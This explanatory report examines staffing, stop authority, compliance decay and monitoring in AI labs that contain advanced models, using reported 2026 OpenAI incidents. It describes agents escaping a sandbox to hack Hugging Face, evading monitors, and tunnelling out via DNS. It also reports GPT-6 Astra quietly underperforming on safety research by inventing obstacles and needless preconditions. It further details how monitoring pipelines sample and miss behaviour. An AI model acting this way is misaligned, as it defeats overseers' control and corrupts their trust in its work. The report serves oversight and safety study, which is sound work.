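# Internal organisation, staffing and compliance culture in institutions that contain advanced AI systems

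## The institutions, the jobs in them and how checking can decay

A containment institution is an organisation that runs advanced AI systems under limits on what those systems can reach or do. Many of these systems are agents, AI models that not only write text but also use tools to run code, open files and send network requests. Developers have to run such models long before they know how the models will behave, in order to train them, test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers, and use them inside the company. Containment is meant to keep a bad action during this period from affecting anything outside.

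AI companies do most of this work, since they build the models and have them first. Government test institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run companies' models to find out what they can do. Outside evaluators, mostly small research groups, also take part. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models after the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has since published a good deal about its procedures, but a company's account of its own rules is better evidence of what staff are supposed to do than of how they behave.

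The basic tool is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment in which a model's actions should not affect outside systems. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation. They restrict what code the model can run and, for some tasks, cut off the internet. A sandbox usually still has one or two connections to outside systems, because a model without any can do little that is worth testing. OpenAI's sandboxes were connected to a server that supplied software packages.

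OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists other layers of protection around the sandbox: virtual machines, a network perimeter that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and monitors. A monitor is a person or automated system that examines a model's actions or written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitors most heavily during training, when it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. The tests that most need strong containment can have the fewest other protections, because testers switch off the filters that would normally block dangerous work to measure what a model could do at its worst. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests this way, according to a technical report it published in August 2026.

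### One alert, from test to restart

Take an invented case. A company has a new model and wants to know how good it is at exploiting flaws in software.

A test designer writes the tasks. Each gives the model a faulty program and a reward for finding a string of text that only a successful break-in should reveal. The designer keeps revising the tasks because fixed tests go stale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. While revising, the designer learns things about the tasks that nobody has written down, for instance that a few dozen of them may have no solution. This matters for containment because a model stuck on an impossible task has a reason to look elsewhere for the answer. OpenAI found that the agents' unauthorised exchanges in July had centred on tasks none of its models had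 ever solved. But the designer in this case passes on only a list of tasks and a line reading "needs standard packages".

The sandbox engineer blocks the internet and opens a connection to the company's package server, which a different team maintains. The engineer knows that the server is internal and approved, while the other team knows that it will fetch things from the open internet on request. The sandbox still has a route to the internet, but nobody notices because nobody knows both facts.

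A research engineer then starts the run and chooses how long the model may work on each task. This time limit affects safety as well as cost and test quality, since in OpenAI's data the agents with more room to reason were more likely to probe their surroundings. The sandbox engineer, who tested the sandbox in spring against a weaker model, may never hear that the limit has been raised.

In the invented case, the model sends the package server a request at 2:10 a.m. for an address that is not a package, and an automated monitor catches it. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes OpenAI's present system, which gives an idea of how such monitoring works. Classifiers that need little compute look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of what they do not, to a second model that reads the agent's recent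 conversation and reasoning. An investigating agent can then reconstruct the case from the full history. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. The monitoring engineers who tune these stages decide what any human will see, which in the invented case is a severity label and a two-line summary.

The human is an on-call analyst doing triage, which means making the first human judgement on whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert. The analyst knows what an attack looks like but did not design the test, and package servers produce traffic all night. Experience may also make the analyst more likely to dismiss alerts. The website LLMBase reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, many of them from the company's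 own deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. The site is a secondary source, but if the figures are roughly right, a reviewer could have cleared many alerts without seeing the kind of behaviour the highest level was meant to catch.

Stop authority is the recognised right of a named person or team to halt a training run, test or release. In many organisations it would belong to the head of a research group. In the invented example, that person is asleep, would be told "odd package traffic, probably nothing", and knows how much a lost night would set back the work. OpenAI has given part of the decision to the people on call. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. The analyst in the example works under a similar rule, cannot clear the alert by twenty to three,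 and pauses the run. OpenAI would like to automate this step where it can. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal for alerts that page someone and pause the run automatically.

In the morning an incident lead collects the facts and the package team blocks the route that the model used. Compliance staff work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities, which is the last stage of the incident procedure in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Then someone must approve the restart, preferably someone other than the person whose experiment is waiting. (At OpenAI, bigger steps, such as moving a model from research into internal use, need a safety review. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may examine the decision and a board committee may oversee it.) The approver hears about the event at fourth or fifth hand,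 and is told about the package server and the fix but not about the impossible tasks or the longer working time.

Nobody in this chain hid anything, but the division of labour and the reporting lines kept information from the people who needed it. Sociologists call this structural secrecy. It happened at OpenAI, where an internal team saw in late May 2026 that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled a security incident on the same package service on 5 July did not know the message board existed.

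### The same form, filled in twice

The person approving the restart has a form with four boxes to tick: cause identified, fix applied, sandbox retested, monitor running. One approver asks the package team what else the server will fetch, gets an engineer to try the trick again with a different sort of request, and finds out whether the retest used the new model or an old one. She signs once the answers satisfy her. Another approver signs after seeing that the package team has closed its repair ticket and that the retest is marked as a pass. Both tick all four boxes, so the completed form doesn't show how carefully either of them checked.

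She was engaged in active scrutiny, asking whether the system was safe, while he was engaged in routine compliance, asking whether someone had completed the step. Everything on his form is true, and an auditor reading the two forms a month later could not tell them apart. Events probably would not reveal the difference either. If the model never looks for another way out, both restarts go well, and he has learned that approving one takes four minutes. Telling the two apart would require a check with a known answer, such as a seeded test, which is a fake threat placed in the normal flow of work to measure and sustain staff attention. Here that could mean deliberately leaving a second hole in the server and seeing who finds it.

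In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a set of hazards from past disasters, one of which is that people perform the actions of risk management as an end in themselves. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. They base this on the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that cases chosen this way can show how deviance becomes normal but not how often it ends in failure. Some insiders also think that examining rules is not enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026, argued that the discussion had to go deeper, to culture, in a statement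 quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

### Why rules and work come apart

A classic sociology paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), gives reasons to expect behaviour like the second approver's, rather than treat it as a lapse that better management would correct. The standard theory held that organisations have departments, job titles and written procedures because these are the efficient way to coordinate complicated work. Yet researchers who studied real organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control anything. Meyer and Rowan set out to explain why organisations have so much formal structure when it so often fails to govern the work.

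Their answer was legitimacy. Laws, professions, courts and public opinion determine what a proper organisation looks like, and organisations adopt the expected parts because going without them looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted as rational whatever their effect on the work. In one of their examples, once environmental safety becomes an established public concern, an organisation needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme. It also needs No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them. Having these brings the organisation trust, resources and a better chance of survival, even if the new department achieves nothing.

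This structure is hard to apply to the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation could defy the rules, admit that they do not fit, or promise reform, but in each case it would lose some of the legitimacy it was after. So it decouples, which means it lets what people do all day differ from the formal structure. Managers delegate to professionals without looking closely, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Goals become vague (hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, treat patients without promising to cure them), and data on results drop out of sight. Decoupling protects the formal structure, since close inspection would only put its failures on record. It also gives the people doing the work room to handle cases as they come.

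Meyer and Rowan argued that people in decoupled organisations assume everyone is doing their job competently and in good faith. Inspecting a colleague closely calls that assumption into question. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies also accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent" and said it can spur people to make things work behind the scenes. The approver who trusted the package team's closed ticket was acting on the same assumption of good faith.

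Meyer and Rowan arranged organisations on a scale, from producers whose output customers can inspect to schools, research units and government offices, whose results are hard to judge. Containment at AI companies looks closer to the schools. It is meant to prevent escapes, and a month without one may mean that the controls are strong or that no model tested them. Some of the companies' structure also comes from outside demands, as the theory would predict. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's and the European Union's. That alone does not make the framework ceremonial. Still, it already set out detection, triage and investigation in May 2026, and in August OpenAI was promising clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Decoupling would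 explain why clearer rules were still needed, but so would OpenAI's own, simpler explanation that misbehaving agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident.

There may also be less decoupling here than in a school. Poor teaching can go unnoticed for years, but the victim of a break-in has its own security staff who may detect it. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

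Kroll and colleagues apply the word "decoupling" to a further gap, between carrying out a control and reducing the risk. The distinction is useful because an institution can follow every rule, which closes Meyer and Rowan's gap, and still not reduce the risk.

### How good checking wears down

Decoupling can be present from the day a rule takes effect, but checking that starts out well can also decay. Suppose analysts must investigate every alert about an unexplained request to an outside address, and the package server triggers six a night, all harmless so far. The analysts begin to close the alerts unread. After a few months this is normal practice, and new analysts learn it as the rule. This is normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because it has not yet led to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying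 the *Challenger* launch.

Production pressure speeds this up by giving everyone a reason to welcome the shortcut. It comes from schedules, budgets or competitors, and it makes safety work look like delay. Vigilance decrement is a more physical problem, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. Distinguishing these problems matters because they need different remedies. Shorter shifts would help a tired analyst but not a rested team that has agreed that package alerts do not count.

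Some organisations, which researchers call high-reliability organisations, seem to resist the decay. They run hazardous technology for long periods with fewer serious accidents than one would expect given the hazards. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples, though AI companies do different jobs and get different feedback from their mistakes, according to a short entry on the Alignment Forum.

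### What routine is good for

An institution that relied on alertness alone would do badly, because people skip steps when they are tired or hurried. Checklists guard against that. Kroll and colleagues cite a saying from aviation that checklists are "written in blood", because people often introduce and enforce them only after a disaster. A good checklist therefore gives a new analyst the lessons of past accidents, even those she has never heard of.

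A procedure can also settle in advance an argument that would go badly at night. According to Barkett and colleagues, schedule pressure before the *Challenger* launch had reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted to wait had to prove the flight unsafe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, so an analyst can pause an expensive run without first having to win a debate with the head of research.

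Fast responses depend on this kind of preparation. In September 2026, Diario TI reports, a model in training at OpenAI used DNS queries (the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones) to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its frontier models while it strengthened containment. Starting a review that quickly takes routine arrangements, including a rota, a pager and agreement on who looks first. It is harder to prescribe what the reviewer does next. The 30-minute rule depends on how the analyst interprets "conclusively", and an analyst who has already closed forty package alerts that month may take only twenty seconds to decide that the evidence on the next one is conclusive.

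## How the leading AI companies staff and organise safety work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have staff in roles similar to those of the analyst, the sandbox engineer and the approver in the invented case, but the companies' public frameworks cover committees in more detail than the roles of the people who do the daily work.

OpenAI has research leaders for three kinds of dangerous ability: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's capacity to speed up AI research. All report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company statement in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A chief information security officer oversees security, while a chief compliance officer and the legal department handle the company's duties under AI laws. After a release, reviewers and investigators look for misuse with the help of automated detection.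 Several departments share monitoring during training, and the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic divides its published safety plan into security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Alignment researchers study whether models behave as intended, and safeguards staff try to prevent misuse. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own specialists write its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for putting the policy into practice. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), the company also uses automated systems to monitor how models behave in internal use, reviews code changes, and uses filters to block some actions.

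According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google DeepMind uses both automated tests and specialist red teams, which deliberately attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. The company assesses harmful content separately from advanced capabilities.

### Who can block a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the company's main process for releasing a model. Staff run automated tests on each covered model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If the evidence is too thin, the group can ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model is over a threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence,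 or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.

The group cannot block a release by itself. It sends all its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This builds some production pressure into the group's instructions, although any company would want the same from its safety committee.

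Leadership can therefore overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule leadership. In 2024 OpenAI turned the board's Safety and Security Committee into an oversight body with the power to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The committee must learn of problems in time to use that power well, and it depends mostly on management to tell it about them.

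Under OpenAI's framework, models that reach the "High" level need adequate safeguards before deployment, but only those at the "Critical" level also need them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The 30-minute rule applies to training runs already under way. The research team is among those paged, so the people who may pause a run include some who are waiting for its results. OpenAI's public description does not specify whose view prevails if the teams disagree. Only the highest severity level pages the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

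After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed until the new requirements were met, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In September the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. These decisions show that OpenAI as a company has been willing to stop work, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen to an on-call analyst who paused an expensive run over odd package traffic. Some of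 the rules will also change because OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Every three to six months, specialists at Anthropic draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board) then receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway.

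The policy doesn't settle what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. If both must approve, the officer has something close to a veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. This seems to include deciding when a marginal-risk argument has become "major", and so when the board and the Trust get a vote.

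Risk Reports are also a poor tool for stopping anything quickly. A model can go into internal use between two reports, and that decision is then reviewed afterwards in the next one. Anthropic has a separate review before internal deployment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments. But the governance rules in the Responsible Scaling Policy contain nothing like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, so they do not specify whether an analyst may pause a run at night.

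Critics and supporters of Anthropic's approach disagree about how much the formal powers matter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counted the veto points among the parts that matter most, but called the policy as a whole a plan of action that rests on trust, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, though not all the changes favoured management. The April revisions let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say over who conducts them, according to Anthropic's log (2026). The research organisation GovAI argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports are useful even when they do not stop Anthropic from proceeding, because they let it declare the industry's level of risk unacceptably high.

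Google DeepMind relies on councils to approve its plans for responding to dangerous model capabilities. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds, which are test results meant to warn that a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan for approval by bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The councils can presumably reject these plans, but the framework does not specify which council makes which decisions or who would prevail in a dispute between a council and Google's management.

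### Reporting a broken rule

Leaders' formal powers are of little use if they don't hear about problems from staff. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy under their own names or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report from options that include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must receive it. The company promises to investigate, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter, including on reports that turned out to be unfounded.

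Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further channels: an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general concerns. In early 2026 the company also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could reveal problems that employees would not formally report. The analysts in the earlier example who had started closing package alerts unread would be unlikely to file a formal complaint against themselves, but one of them might ask whether the practice was a violation.

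At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full Risk Reports and could notice if the public version were misleading. OpenAI employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive material. They can also raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework, and the company says it tracks and investigates these concerns.

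About once a year, Anthropic hires an outside party to check whether it followed its own main procedures. By design, the review does not assess whether the outcomes were good. An earlier self-assessment shows why this limit matters. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An auditor could find the delay by checking dates, but noticing the weak evaluations required knowing how to test a model well. Weak evaluations are also the more serious fault, because they can make a dangerous model look harmless.

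### How many people do the work

The companies do not publish how many people work on safety. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked them for figures for a March 2026 article, which Mint carried. They declined, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Glass.ai identified 373 working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, including 119 at Anthropic.

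Glass.ai got these numbers by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. This method misses anyone who does not describe their work online. But the firm also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and need not be employees. The estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

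OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. Anthropic said the count "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety was part of every key team. xAI did not reply.

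This estimate is too rough to rank the companies, but specialists are probably a small minority, since doubling the count would still leave them below 7% of staff. The count is of little use for judging containment, because Glass.ai's category ranged from aligning models with human values to keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health. A company with hundreds of safety researchers could still have a single overworked person triaging alerts, so assessing its sandboxes would require knowing how many people maintain them, how many are on call on a Sunday night, and how many alerts each of them reads.

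Staff numbers also exclude the computing power that companies devote to safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is a substantial amount, but it goes towards detection, and the figure does not show how carefully anyone reads the results.

### Separate teams or safety in every team

Anthropic's reply to the Glass.ai estimate raises the old industry question of whether safety should be a separate team's job or part of everyone's.

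OpenAI's best-known attempt at a separate safety team was Superalignment, which it announced in 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly on leaving that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research.

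OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own name and leaders, but others controlled the computing power it needed, so the case does not show that separate teams fail in general. Because the team was separate, outsiders noticed when it disappeared. If OpenAI had spread the same researchers across a dozen teams and gradually moved them to product work, nobody outside might have known.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Constantin points out that both accounts describe largely the same arrangement, in which different leaders are responsible for different subjects. Constantin's article raises the concern that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. OpenAI's answer implies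 that Jain has one, since all the leaders report to her. That may be enough for planned reviews, where everyone knows what to send her, but it would help less with a problem that falls between two teams' responsibilities, like the one with the package server.

There is a good case for spreading safety work across teams. The engineer who maintains a system knows how it fails, while a safety specialist from another department may not know what to ask. People may also stop looking for hazards once they think that is another department's job. The main argument for a separate team is that researchers can be under pressure to overlook problems. A researcher whose promotion depends on a successful run has a reason to judge an alert unimportant, even if she sincerely cares about safety.

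A separate safety team does not remove the pressure either. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, a dedicated group in a company that says it embeds safety everywhere. When he quit in February 2026, his farewell note described pressures "to set aside what matters most". One resignation letter is weak evidence about a company, but Sharma worked in the kind of team that was supposed to protect its staff from such pressure.

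Separating the work from the authority resolves much of the disagreement. Engineers in every team can do the daily checking, but the authority to refuse a restart should belong to someone who has no experiment waiting. That person needs enough staff to investigate without relying on the team that wants to go ahead.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated companies have a standard way to combine the two, called three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take risks in their ordinary work, such as traders, and who must control those risks. The second line is risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits, give expert advice and challenge the first line's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board so that the chief executive cannot quietly suppress its findings.

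In the three lines of defence model, an AI company's sandbox engineer and the research engineer who starts a run would be in the first line. OpenAI's safety department and its Safety Advisory Group resemble the second. The third line, internal audit, is harder to find. OpenAI reassesses its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year, and outside auditors examine its information security. Anthropic promises an annual outside review and regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, but does not specify who does the internal reviews. Neither company's framework describes a permanent department that examines the management of catastrophic risk and answers to the board.

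Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits the model imperfectly, because the same person approves deployments, oversees and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, and receives complaints about breaches of it. A bank would normally split these duties, since an official who approved a decision is badly placed to judge whether it broke the rules. Anthropic's alternative channels for complaints reduce the problem, but they work only when an employee decides to complain, whereas an auditor would check for breaches without waiting for a complaint.

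The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposes an internal audit department in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argues that auditors could find risk controls that do not work, give the board a more accurate view of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

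The last of these may be the most serious for AI. Few people can tell a strong evaluation from a weak one, and most of them probably have better-paid work building or testing models. An audit department without them would fall back on checking forms, and it would pass both restart forms in the invented case. It would do better if it ran seeded tests or reopened a random sample of dismissed alerts.

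### Expertise from older industries

David Robinson criticised OpenAI partly over its staffing. He was the company's Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by thezvi, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague who had experience making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human mistake does not cause a disaster.

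Robinson connected this gap to speed. He argued that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch and relied too heavily on "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. According to People Matters, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The reply, as reported, addresses the complaint about speed but not whether the company employs anyone from aviation or nuclear safety.

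Joshua Achiam of OpenAI came closer to agreeing. He called the core of the criticism, that the AI field has not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields, "substantial and correct". But he considered the problem recent, saying that practices that worked a year earlier, for the models of 2025, were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Robinson had also called this a new need. thezvi disagreed with both on that point, arguing that a company must prepare for future models and that ordinary safety failures had been limiting AI's usefulness for years.

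Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment because he thought it had excused sloppiness. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, replied that it had been a great success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. That defence works better for flaws that only appear in use, but Brundage objected to releasing systems with flaws that the company already knew about.

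Robinson's observation is one person's memory, which he qualified himself, and he could have overlooked colleagues in security or infrastructure. It also leaves open how much an aviation engineer could contribute. He thinks alignment is an unsolved scientific problem that more resources and effort alone would not solve. Nobody can yet calculate when a model will try to get out of its sandbox the way a reactor engineer can calculate how a pump fails. Outside experience may be most useful in containment, because much of that work involves access rights, shift handovers, alarms and the authority to shut things down, which other industries know well.

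### Training and qualifications

A nuclear plant or an airline would be expected to publish how it trains its control room staff or pilots, or at least to show its regulator. The AI companies' frameworks contain very little about training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that employees and contractors undergo screening and regular training, but it lists this under protection against insider threats, so the training may be mostly about security. The framework does not specify what the training covers, how long it lasts or whether anyone can fail it. It also mentions round-the-clock incident response without describing how responders qualify.

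Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers of a Risk Report to have significant experience in evaluating dangerous abilities, to understand how such evaluations can mislead, and to have no financial interest in the company. The policy contains no comparable requirements for the employees who run the evaluations or read the alerts, and it does not mention emergency drills.

Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. These tests show whether the software raises an alert, but not whether the person who receives it at 2:30 a.m. would know what to do or dare to do it. A drill for staff would send the on-call team a realistic false alarm without warning and measure how long they took to pause the run. Neither framework requires such a drill or sets a qualifying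 examination, a maximum shift length or a limit on alerts per analyst. The companies may have internal rules on all of this, but outsiders cannot check them.

### AI agents as safety staff

AI companies increasingly use AI for safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and it already uses agents to try to provoke bad behaviour in the models it tests. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, review the risk assessment in its August *Risk Report*, and the report includes that review. Anthropic also built an automated system to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It compared the system with human bug-bounty participants who had attacked its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. Anthropic aimed to match or beat the participants' combined findings, and it declared the goal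 complete in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Finding jailbreaks is well suited to automation because success is easy to check, but safety work that depends on judgement is harder to automate. Kumari reports that in an Anthropic test from August 2026, a model judging safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers would agree with one another.

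OpenAI has found that a model may do worse work on safety tasks without telling anyone. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, the company first learned on 20 August 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was adding needless preconditions to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

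OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same underlying code. Variable and function names, comments and documentation made one task in each pair look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI measured how much of the work the model completed using a list of criteria the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

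Open refusals explain only a little of this difference. When OpenAI removed them, a gap of 5 percentage points remained. The gap fell to 4.7 points when OpenAI removed the cases where Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help, and to 0.75 points when OpenAI also removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt.

| Share of requests in employees' daily use of Astra | Safety and alignment | Capabilities |
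|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shows a decision to withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Reasoning expresses an ethical doubt | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Open refusal | 1.63% | 0.56% |

Explicit secret withholding is rare in daily use, but OpenAI says the measured rate may be a lower bound. Most of the gap in the experiment came from cases where the reasoning showed no explicit decision to withhold, which is also why OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

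Excessive caution seems to be the most likely reason that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. Much safety research looks harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor so that researchers can improve the monitor. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, although the company could not rule out motives that did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought that such tasks resemble those a model has learned to refuse, but not closely enough for it to refuse openly. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. These views are compatible, because a model can have an understandable reason for its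 reluctance and still be unreliable because it hides that reluctance.

OpenAI has not found the cause of the gap, which grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one automated grader used in that training tended to rate quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full completion, but the company could not establish that this grader was responsible.

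The percentages come from one set of difficult coding tasks on which Astra completed little under either description, so they do not mean that it would do 40% less of all safety work. They do show a kind of failure that ordinary supervision handles badly. If an assistant refuses, the researcher finds someone else, but if it quietly does less, she may conclude that her idea doesn't work and drop a method that would have made models safer. Telling Astra to be careful, as a manager might tell a junior employee, widened its gap by half.

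Adding more copies of Astra would not help much, since they would probably share its reluctance. Human colleagues differ more, so one may notice what another avoids. The researcher whose project had stalled discovered the problem by trying another model. A company could routinely give a sample of safety tasks to two different models and compare the results, but it would have to pay for the extra computing power and keep staff who can recognise good work.

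## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and how staff handled the warnings

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. People at OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble three times, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the work had continued or soon resumed.

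These signs raised two questions. The first was whether a service was secure, which meant finding out whether somebody had got in, how they did it, and whether the hole had been closed. The second was whether the model was behaving as it should. Settling the first question can make the second more urgent. If an attack on a company server turns out to come from the company's own test, there is no intruder, but the model is attacking things nobody told it to attack.

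On 26 August, OpenAI published a blog post and a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. The analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the two groups had agreed terms with OpenAI at the outset for an inquiry into how the models behaved. METR (2026) details how the agents collaborated and why they joined an attack that they recognised as outside their tasks. Almost all the evidence about which employees knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

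### Three warnings before the breach

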